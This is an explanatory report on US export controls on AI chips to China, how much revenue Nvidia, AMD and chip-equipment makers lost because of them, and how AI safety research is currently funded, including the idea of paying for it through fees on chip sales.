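# Chip firms' losses from US export controls, and paying for AI safety research through fees and market access

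## What do the US chip controls restrict, and who pays for AI safety research now?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022. To ship a controlled chip there, a firm needs an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. The licence permits the firm to send a given item to a given buyer or country. Chip firms, especially Nvidia, have reported billions of dollars in lost sales. Since August 2025 the US government has also asked for a share of the sales it does allow, at first 15% and later 25%.

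AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and testable for serious harm, and includes governments' evaluations of new models. Companies and philanthropists pay for much of it, and public funding depends mostly on legislatures' appropriations. Fees for market access could in principle replace those appropriations. Whether that would be lawful or wise depends first on what US chip controls restrict and how much funding the research gets now.

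### Why AI chips matter

Training or running a large AI model mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for graphics and gaming, do huge numbers of these multiplications in parallel, so they suit AI far better than general-purpose processors do. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have doubled in speed at 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, every 1.43 years. By the estimates they cite, the computation that large models require has grown faster, doubling every six to ten months. A developer who wants to keep up therefore has to buy more chips as well as better ones.

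China has engineers, electricity and capital but few good chips. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Feith (2026) called computing power the likely deciding factor in the AI contest between the United States and China. Feith said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, the main Chinese maker, and cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Feith wants tighter controls and chose evidence that supports them, but executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained of the same shortage.

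### Licences and bans

A licence requirement forbids shipping without permission, so its effect depends almost entirely on how officials treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant shows why its shipment deserves an exception. Under "case-by-case review", they have no default answer and judge each application on its facts, though they can still refuse it.

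A presumption of denial works much like a ban, partly because it discourages firms from applying for licenses. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced this presumption with a less strict standard for one class of chips. In the paperwork section of *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS estimated that the change would bring about 100 more applications a year, since firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

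The standards and the list of controlled chips have both changed repeatedly:

- October 2022: BIS begins to require licences for shipments of the most powerful AI chips to China.
- October 2023: BIS rewrites its technical thresholds and catches the A800 and H800, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to escape the first rule. Nvidia responds with a weaker chip for China, the H20.
- April 2025: The government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence too, and sales stop. It reverses course three months later, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
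- August 2025: Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to hand over 15% of their revenue from permitted chip sales to China.
- January 2026: BIS opens the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, to case-by-case review. A 25% import tariff on such chips takes effect the same week.
- November 2026: BIS extends its licence requirement to chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

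The January 2026 rule attaches several conditions to a licence but charges no fee for it. An applicant must certify that the sale will not cause delays for US customers, and that its shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country. The Chinese buyer must have procedures to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

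The relaxation was also narrow, covering only exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, still faced a presumption of denial, so on paper the same firm had better odds of getting a licence for a data centre in Shenzhen than for one in Kuala Lumpur. Still, Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

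US permission to sell the chips led to few deliveries. In January 2026, Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s, and officials reportedly told companies not to buy them unless necessary, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). According to Feith, China had received none as of April. By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite having US approval, Deccan Chronicle reported in *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

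### The November 2026 rules on remote access

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy a chip could rent one in Southeast Asia, or even in Virginia, and train models on it over the internet. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

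A second gap seems to have opened by accident. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration made the existing limits on Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries part of a wider scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that scheme in May 2025 and did not formally replace it. On Feith's reading, this let subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore buy servers full of Blackwells, the Nvidia generation above the H200, until BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that they needed a licence. Feith also cites an estimate that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be a third of China's total AI computing power. The range is too wide to put much weight on that fraction, but even the low estimate is a lot of chips.

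BIS filed its answer on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on publication three days later. The politics around it were unusually messy. A week earlier Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury Secretary had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the rule, a detail that BIS itself volunteered in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

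The Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* makes two main changes. First, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for a user. Second, chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence because of the risk of diversion. American companies that meet reporting rules are exempt from this second requirement.

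Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, counted across all data centres that an operator has linked to work as one. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, which is far more than a university laboratory would rent but far fewer than a leading developer uses to train a model.

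BIS will review these applications case by case, so renting remains possible with permission. But the department wrote that the restrictions "will undermine" Chinese companies' use of American chips to train advanced models, which suggests it won't grant permission freely. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and industry will probably lobby over the threshold.

### Who pays for safety research

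The clearest public figures come from the UK, where the AI Security Institute, a government body, tests powerful AI models before release and researches their risks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). These sums cover the whole institute, including staff and testing. The department described the later sums as enough "to maintain current operations", though inflation would reduce what a flat £60 million can buy.

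The government changed its mind a year later, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, without specifying a period. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to about $161 million. If the Treasury spread the money evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, the institute would have about £100 million a year in total.

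Larger published figures mostly cover things other than AI safety research. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported more than £700 million for "AI safety and British tech firms", of which about a sixth is new money for the institute. Much of the rest goes to cyber defence, biosecurity and investment in British companies. The package also includes a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, which is valuable but does not make AI systems more controllable. The credits are valued at list price, and supplying them may cost the companies much less.

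It is also hard to tell how much research councils, the public bodies that fund university science, spend on AI safety. UKRI, the umbrella body for Britain's councils, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, an average of £400 million a year. Its priorities include explainable AI and systems that keep a human in the loop, which are both close to safety research, but also AI that runs on small devices, among other things. Only part of the money therefore goes to safety, and there is no published figure for that part.

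The nearest US equivalent to the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. For the 2024 fiscal year, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, Congress set aside up to $10 million for it within the budget of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. That figure is too old to be a good guide to spending in 2026. By comparison, the spending package that both chambers of Congress had passed by mid-January 2026 gave BIS at least $10 million just to enforce the restrictions on AI chips, as Mayer Brown noted.

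Philanthropic funding has been on a similar scale to government funding. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest private funder (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), expected to spend about $40 million on grants to outside researchers through a single call for technical safety proposals in early 2025, not counting its other AI grants.

The AI companies probably spend more than all of these, since they employ large safety teams and own the computers. A comparable total is hard to calculate because safety researchers share equipment, and often whole projects, with colleagues who are improving the product. Companies can also easily withdraw their money. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, but disbanded the team within a year.

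### Ways to raise the money

Suppose a town wants to keep its swimming pool open. An appropriation is the council's vote, usually yearly, to spend public money on the pool. A tax is money that residents must pay into the town's general funds whether or not they swim. A levy is a narrower compulsory charge, perhaps on every hotel in town, which the hotels owe even if none of their guests use the pool. A user fee is the price of a ticket, which pays for the visitor's own swim. Earmarking means passing a bylaw that reserves the proceeds of one of these charges for the pool.

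A developer's payment to a government laboratory for testing its model is something like a user fee. A charge set as a percentage of chip sales looks more like a levy or a tax, because the seller gets no service that costs the government nearly that much.

People look beyond government appropriations partly because the sums are small and partly because they can change. DSIT said its four-year figures were a guide, and it kept the power to move money between years and away from programmes that disappoint. This uncertainty makes it hard for a research group to hire for a five-year project. The British institute went from a planned cut to a large increase within twelve months, and a less sympathetic government could reverse the increase just as quickly. The US government dropped the word "safety" from the name of its own institute in June 2025, after a change of president.

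The chip trade is a tempting source of funding because the sums are much larger. A quarter of $1 billion in chip sales is $250 million, about three times what Britain had planned to spend on its institute in a year. Chip firms put their lost business in China at many billions of dollars.

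## How much revenue have chip firms lost?

Nvidia has lost the most. It says it lost about $10.5 billion of sales in under four months of 2025, but figures for the same episode range from $4.5 billion to about $190 billion because they measure different things.

A write-down is an accounting charge for stock and purchase commitments that have lost value. It is based on what the goods cost the firm, which is usually much less than the price it hoped to get, and the firm can reverse part of it if it later finds a buyer. Forgone sales are the revenue a firm says it would have earned if the government had allowed it to ship. The firm knows its order book better than anyone, but auditors can't check sales that never happened, and a firm lobbying against a rule has an incentive to give a high estimate.

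Large companies usually tell investors roughly how much revenue to expect next quarter. A new export rule may lower that forecast, but actual revenue can still turn out higher or lower than the new figure. A fall in market value is a loss to shareholders rather than to the firm. Share prices depend on investors' guesses about all future profits, so a company's market value can fall in one day by many times the sales at stake.

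### Nvidia and the H20

For the quarter to 27 April 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips before the licence requirement of 9 April and had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and for supplies it had committed to buy.

Nvidia had first warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. The final figure was lower because the company found other uses for some of the materials. The charge cut its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, from 71.3% to 61.0% and reduced after-tax profit by about $3.7 billion. Nvidia still made $18.8 billion in net income that quarter.

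Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the first 72 days of the quarter, or about $64 million a day. To make the $2.5 billion of "lost" sales as well, it would have needed to sell at about twice that pace for the remaining 19 days. That is quite possible, since hardware firms often ship heavily at the end of a quarter and Chinese buyers had good reason to stock up before a ban. But if they were stocking up, some of the "lost" sales were purchases they would otherwise have made later in the year.

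For the following quarter, Nvidia forecast revenue of $45.0 billion and said that this reflected a loss of about $8.0 billion in H20 sales. The loss is the difference between that forecast and the roughly $53 billion Nvidia would have forecast without the new rule. People often call it a cut to the forecast, but Nvidia forecasts only one quarter at a time and had never published a higher number for that quarter. Adding the $8.0 billion to the $2.5 billion gives the $10.5 billion above, provided that the $8.0 billion doesn't include orders left over from April.

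Nvidia's share price fell by about 7% on 16 April 2025, the day after the company disclosed the expected charge. This took roughly $190 billion off its market value, about 35 times the charge. Not all of the fall can be attributed to the H20, because investors were also worried about tariffs, and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, had reported disappointing orders that morning. The shares later recovered, and by July Nvidia had become the first company worth $4 trillion.

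### What happened to the unsold chips

On the call about its April results, *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Nvidia said that the H20 "does not have a market outside of China". (Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so its fiscal 2026 is mostly calendar 2025.) This was slightly too pessimistic, since three months later Nvidia (2025) reported about $650 million of H20 sales to a customer that the restrictions did not cover. Those sales let it reverse $180 million of the write-down. It sold no H20s to customers in China that quarter.

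The $180 million was a reduction in Nvidia's costs, and its revenue from those chips was more than three times as large. Fortune (2025) mistakenly described the $180 million as a benefit to Nvidia's "topline", meaning its revenue.

The government began reviewing H20 licences again in late July. When Nvidia held its *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) in August, some Chinese customers had licences but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told analysts that H20 sales might reach $2 billion to $5 billion in the next quarter if political conditions allowed. Actual sales that quarter were about $50 million. Nvidia said in November that large orders had never materialised, and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition inside China. In its annual report the following February, the company reported total H20 revenue of about $60 million under the August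 licences.

The company's forecast was far off, even though it knows its customers very well and was looking only three months ahead. That is a good reason not to multiply the previous quarter's $8.0 billion estimate by four and call the result an annual loss. The estimate itself may still have been right, because Chinese buyers' willingness to order, or Beijing's willingness to let them, may have changed over the summer.

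Jensen Huang later gave an even larger number, estimating on the November 2025 call that China was a market worth about $50 billion a year. That figure represents potential sales, which Nvidia would have to share with Huawei and others. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers in its best year so far was half that, on the most generous count.

### China's share of Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's annual accounts provide a check on all this because they record actual sales. These figures come from the *Segment Information* note in Nvidia's annual report and from its quarterly report for July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). They cover all of Nvidia's products, including graphics cards for gaming, and count Hong Kong as part of China.

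| Period | Revenue from China | Total revenue | China's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

China's share of revenue halved in the year of the H20 ban, but revenue from China fell by only about a fifth, or $5.4 billion. Most of the drop in share came from growth elsewhere. If Chinese customers had spent as much as the year before, China's share would still have fallen from 19% to about 11%.

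The $5.4 billion is also only about half of the $10.5 billion in forgone sales that Nvidia estimated. Both figures can be right, because the $5.4 billion is the drop from the previous year's sales, while Nvidia's estimate is the shortfall from the higher sales it expected as its business in China grew.

A bigger problem is that Nvidia has changed how it counts revenue from China. In late 2025 it began to sort revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters, as The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains. The change raised its China revenue for the year to January 2025 from $17.1 billion (13% of the total) to $25.0 billion (19%). Comparing an old annual report with a new one could therefore show a surge or a collapse in China revenue that comes purely from the change of method.

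The headquarters method can overstate or understate sales to China. If a Chinese company buys servers for a data centre in Malaysia, the sale counts as Chinese, although the chips never enter China. The method also misses chips that reach China through foreign manufacturers, such as a Taiwanese company that builds them into servers for Shanghai, because it counts those sales as Taiwanese. Nvidia warns in its quarterly report that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the direct customer's headquarters.

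This probably explains why Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China almost doubled from a year earlier, to $7.9 billion, in the quarter to July 2026, even though the company was telling investors to assume no sales of AI processors for data centres in China. Gaming cards and networking equipment must account for some of that revenue. Some may also come from Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, if Feith is right that they could buy advanced chips until the end of May. Nvidia doesn't publish the breakdown, so the $7.9 billion is a poor measure of both what it shipped to China and what the export controls cost it.

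### The H200

The H200 should have replaced the H20. In February 2026, a month after BIS relaxed its policy, the US government licensed small amounts for specific Chinese customers. Nvidia had earned nothing from those licenses when it published its annual report later that month. In August it reported small H200 sales to China and a $400 million write-down. The write-down was a tenth of the H20 charge and about 0.4% of the $96.2 billion in total revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported for the quarter.

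Sales then rose sharply before stopping. Nvidia's sales to China of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Kress, who was interim chief executive between Huang's resignation and his return, told analysts on 17 November that the company was "no longer shipping" these products to China and had left them out of its next forecast. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

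The $2.4 billion in licensed sales was minor for Nvidia, which reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for that quarter on the same day, so licensed sales made up about 2%. It was by far the highest quarterly figure for licensed sales since the H20 ban. The amount matters much more to a government that hopes to take a percentage of permitted sales, because it collects nothing on sales that don't happen.

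Nvidia's forecasts don't help measure what the halt will cost, because they have excluded Chinese data-centre processors since at least February 2026. The February forecast was $78.0 billion for the quarter to April, the May forecast was $91.0 billion and the August forecast was $108.0 billion. Actual revenue beat the forecast every time, by between $3.6 billion and $7.8 billion. In the most recent quarter, licensed sales to China explain less than a third of the excess. A forecast that assumes no sales to China is a cautious starting point, and the difference between it and a higher forecast isn't a loss.

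Another write-down may follow. Reuters reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. It is unclear who owns them. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales that quarter included all of them, they would have sold for $4,000 each, but an H200 normally sells for well over $20,000. So either the estimate of 600,000 is much too high or most of the chips were not part of those sales. At $20,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $12 billion.

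If the chips belong to Nvidia, it has a much better chance of selling them elsewhere than it had with the weaker H20. Kress said on 1 December that demand for Nvidia's AI equipment still exceeded supply despite the new export controls, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). A firm that can sell everything it makes loses relatively little when one customer drops out, although moving the chips out of Hong Kong to another buyer might require a licence.

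### AMD

AMD lost less than Nvidia and fared better in the end. Its chip for China, the MI308, came under the same licence requirement in April 2025. AMD told investors to expect a charge of up to about $800 million for inventory and purchase commitments, and it took a charge of about that size in the quarter to June. It also estimated that the rule would reduce its 2025 revenue by $1.5 billion, including $700 million in that quarter.

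AMD then got licences and, unlike Nvidia, found customers. In the last quarter of 2025 it sold about $390 million of MI308s to China and reversed about $360 million of its earlier $800 million charge. It had therefore reversed nearly half of the charge within six months, while Nvidia reversed 4% of its own in the quarter after taking it. Listing AMD's full charge as a permanent loss greatly overstates what the company lost.

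AMD's $1.5 billion estimate is harder to judge because the company made it in May 2025, when it expected to sell no more MI308s that year. The $390 million should presumably be subtracted, which leaves about $1.1 billion, or roughly 3% of AMD's $34.6 billion revenue for 2025.

### Equipment makers

The October 2022 rules also restricted the machines that factories use to make advanced chips. The main American suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. None of them had a product designed for China that could suddenly become worthless, as the H20 did, so nearly all their reported losses are lowered forecasts.

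In the autumn of 2022, Applied Materials expected to lose up to $2.5 billion of revenue in its 2023 financial year. Lam expected to lose $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023, and KLA $600 million to $900 million. These forecasts total between $5 billion and $6 billion, more than the H20 charge Nvidia took two and a half years later.

Despite the forecast, Applied Materials' revenue from China held steady and then rose. It was about $7.2 billion in the company's 2023 financial year, almost exactly the same as in 2022, and $10.1 billion in 2024. Chinese factories that could no longer buy tools for the most advanced chips bought very large quantities of tools for older ones. Applied may well have lost the $2.5 billion in restricted orders, and its sales might have been higher still without the rules.

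ASML had the same experience under export rules that the Netherlands adopted partly because of American pressure. In early 2024, it expected the restrictions to affect 10% to 15% of its sales in China that year. Its revenue from China still rose, from about €7.3 billion in 2023 to €10.2 billion in 2024.

Sometimes the predicted loss doesn't happen. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Applied Materials told investors that this would cost it about $110 million that quarter and $600 million in its 2026 financial year. In November Washington suspended the rule for a year as part of a truce with Beijing. Applied then said it could make the $600 million of shipments after all, though news stories from October still give the figure as an expected loss.

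### Intel and Micron

Intel and Micron have disclosed much less. In May 2024 the Commerce Department revoked some of Intel's licences to sell to a customer in China, which press reports identified as Huawei. Intel responded that its revenue for the quarter would stay within its forecast range of $12.5 billion to $13.5 billion, but below the midpoint. Investors could infer from this that the loss was noticeable, but very little about its size.

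Micron, a memory-chip maker often listed among the victims of the export controls, had its best-known loss because of a Chinese restriction on purchases. In May 2023 China's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. Micron said in June that about half of its revenue from customers with headquarters in China was at risk, equal to a low double-digit percentage of its total revenue. The ban may have been retaliation for American controls, but no American licence would have restored the sales.

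### Why the figures don't add up to a total

The main reported losses are:

| Firm | Period | Measure | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Quarter to April 2025 | Write-down (H20) | $4.5 billion, of which $180 million later reversed |
| Nvidia | Quarter to April 2025 | Forgone sales (H20) | $2.5 billion |
| Nvidia | Quarter to July 2025 | Lowered forecast (H20) | About $8.0 billion |
| Nvidia | 16 April 2025 | Fall in market value | About $190 billion, since regained |
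| Nvidia | Reported August 2026 | Write-down (H200) | $400 million |
| AMD | Quarter to June 2025 | Write-down (MI308) | About $800 million, of which $360 million later reversed |
| AMD | 2025 | Lowered forecast (MI308) | $1.5 billion |
| Applied Materials | Financial year 2023 | Lowered forecast | Up to $2.5 billion |
| Lam Research | 2023 | Lowered forecast | $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion |
| KLA | 2023 | Lowered forecast | $600 million to $900 million |
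| Applied Materials | Financial year 2026 | Lowered forecast | $600 million, later withdrawn |
| ASML | 2024 | Lowered forecast | 10% to 15% of sales in China |

Nvidia's $4.5 billion write-down after the H20 ban covers many of the same chips as its $2.5 billion and $8.0 billion in forgone sales, so adding the three figures to get a total cost of $15 billion would count those chips twice.

Suppose a chip costs $4,000 to make and sells for $10,000. Nvidia makes a $6,000 profit if it sells the chip. If the government blocks the sale after Nvidia has made the chip, and nobody else buys it, Nvidia loses $4,000. The difference between the two outcomes is $10,000, the full price of the lost sale. Adding the $4,000 write-down would count the cost of the chip twice and give $14,000.

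If the government instead blocks the sale before Nvidia has made the chip or ordered the parts, Nvidia loses only the $6,000 profit, because it never spends the $4,000. In that case, even the lost sale alone overstates the loss. The H20 figures include both kinds of chip, in proportions that Nvidia hasn't published, so the lost pre-tax profit was probably somewhat below $10.5 billion, assuming the company's estimate of what it would have sold is right.

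Adding the companies' estimated losses together can also overstate the total. Nvidia and AMD were competing for some of the same Chinese customers, and each estimated its losses separately, so both may have counted an order that only one of them could have won.

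## How much of the loss did the export controls cause?

The export controls probably caused most of Nvidia's lost sales between April and July 2025, when it had a chip made for China, customers who wanted it and no licence to ship. They explain much less of the shortfall in 2026, when the US licensed far more H200s than China let in. Nvidia could also sell elsewhere much of what it couldn't sell in China, so the controls reduced its total revenue by less than they reduced its revenue from China.

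Judging how much an export rule cost a firm requires estimating what the firm would have earned if the government had never issued the rule and everything else had stayed the same. The cost is the difference between that estimate and what the firm actually earned across all markets. Firms usually estimate their forgone sales by counting only the sales that the rule blocked. This method ignores revenue from chips they sold to other buyers instead, and assumes that every blocked sale would have gone ahead without the rule.

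The estimated loss also depends on which rules are assumed away. Without the H20 licence requirement of April 2025, Nvidia would have gone on selling China a deliberately weakened chip. If there had been no chip controls since October 2022, it could have offered Chinese buyers its best products for four years. Nobody can estimate the loss in that second case with much confidence, because Huawei and Beijing's policy might also look quite different by now.

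### Beijing's limits on imports

H200s can reach Chinese data centres only if BIS licenses their export and the Chinese authorities let them in, so the stricter government decides how many arrive.

BIS approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026 (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026, carrying a Reuters report). Companies had asked to ship more than 3.4 million. Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s (BigGo Finance, *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%*, 2026). But the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

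Deliveries of H200s came late and in small numbers. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far (Reuters via AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first known deliveries in August. By early November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 each (Reuters via AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

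By August, China was issuing import licences case by case. US licences allowed Chinese companies up to 100,000 chips each, but the companies had to keep most of these outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* noted that Hong Kong, the obvious place to put them, lacks the electricity to run them. The Information reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total for the mainland.

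At a rough price of $25,000 a chip, the 580,000 licensed H200s would have brought Nvidia $14.5 billion. Nvidia's actual licensed sales were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026 and less than $1 billion in the quarter before. If Beijing did set the reported ceiling of 200,000 chips, Nvidia could have sold at most $5 billion worth, however many H200s BIS licensed.

The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong also suggest that Beijing held back sales, but that number is doubtful. It comes from two anonymous people and slightly exceeds the number that BIS had licensed by the end of May. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler's "very small quantity" in mid-July included Hong Kong, so nearly all of the 600,000 would have had to arrive within four months. BIS may have issued more licences over the summer,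 and the chips may then have arrived quickly. The gap between licences and sales is large even without these chips, so the case that Beijing held back sales doesn't depend on them.

Beijing had several possible motives. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, suggested that vague, informal limits gave China leverage before a summit with President Trump and kept orders flowing to Huawei. Beijing also worries about depending on American technology, and US restrictions have given it good reason to. Some of the blocked H200 sales could therefore count as losses from the 2022 controls, but US restrictions don't fully explain the worry, because China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years before 2022.

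The cause of Nvidia's lost H20 sales changed over time. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the ten weeks before the April 2025 rule, so Beijing wasn't blocking them then. In August, after the US had begun to license the chip again, the orders didn't come. The three-month ban may also have contributed to that, by giving customers a reason to look for other suppliers.

### Chips that Nvidia could sell elsewhere

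In an invented example, a firm plans to sell 100,000 chips in China at $25,000 each, for $2.5 billion. A new rule blocks the sales, and the firm sells the same chips elsewhere for $23,000 each, or $2.3 billion. It could truthfully report $2.5 billion in forgone sales to China, but its revenue is only $0.2 billion lower than planned. If it found buyers for only half of the chips, its revenue would be $1.35 billion lower than planned.

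The example works only if the other customers would otherwise have gone without chips. If they would have bought 100,000 different chips from the same firm, the firm loses those sales instead and is still $2.5 billion short. The loss therefore depends on whether the firm has more orders than it can fill.

Nvidia almost certainly has more demand for its advanced chips than it can supply. CNAS quotes the chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, as saying that its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. Nvidia's H200 needs the same TSMC manufacturing process and packaging as its newer Blackwell chips. It also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix, which makes about 60% of the world's supply, had sold out through 2026, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its main customers'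 demand.

Nvidia's statements are consistent with this. In November 2025 Nvidia told analysts that cloud companies had sold out of computing capacity, and named memory and chip manufacturing among the constraints. A year later it had raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It also signed agreements with two makers of substrates, the boards that connect a chip to the rest of a computer, to expand their production.

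While supply is this limited, a Blackwell made for China would usually mean one fewer for a customer in Texas or Norway. The US ban on selling Blackwells to China therefore probably costs Nvidia little revenue for now, even though it closes off what may be the largest part of the Chinese market. The ban may still keep Nvidia's prices lower than they would otherwise be. If Chinese companies could bid for the same chips, Nvidia might be able to charge every customer more.

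Scarcity also complicates H200 licences, which require exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. CNAS argues that nobody can credibly promise this while factories and memory makers have no spare capacity. If CNAS is right, sales to China mostly displace other sales, so losing them costs little. Nvidia's losses are larger if it has chips to spare for China, but then supply isn't as tight as it tells investors.

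The H200 falls in between. CNAS estimates that American purchases of H200s have largely levelled off since early 2025, because buyers moved to Blackwell. Nvidia's $400 million write-down of excess H200 stock suggests that finished chips of an older model can be hard to sell even when customers are waiting for newer ones.

### Why the H20 is different

The invented example doesn't describe the H20 well, because Nvidia had cut the chip's computing speed to satisfy US limits, and a customer free to buy an H100 or H200 had little reason to want one. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) found that no American cloud company offered H20s for rent in late 2024. After the ban, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside the restrictions, about 6% of the $10.5 billion in sales that it said it had lost. For H20s already in stock, the forgone sales are therefore close to the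 real fall in revenue.

Cancelling the H20s that Nvidia had yet to make presumably freed some factory capacity for chips that other customers wanted, since the H20 belongs to the same Hopper family as the H200. Switching production takes months, because a factory can't turn a half-finished H20 into a Blackwell, so most of the extra revenue would have arrived after the quarter in which Nvidia reported the loss. The $10.5 billion is therefore probably too high an estimate of the revenue lost over the whole year, though by a much smaller proportion than in the example.

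### Chinese competitors

Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would have taken some of Nvidia's sales even without US controls, but not all of them, because they can't make enough chips. CNAS averaged forecasts from Bloomberg and the research firm SemiAnalysis to estimate that China's 2026 output would equal the computing power of 390,000 H200s. Exporters had asked BIS for permission to ship 3.4 million chips in six months. Some of those were weaker than an H200 and some customers may have padded their orders, but the difference is far too large for padding to explain.

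Prices also suggest that Chinese buyers lacked a good domestic substitute. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000), about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources.

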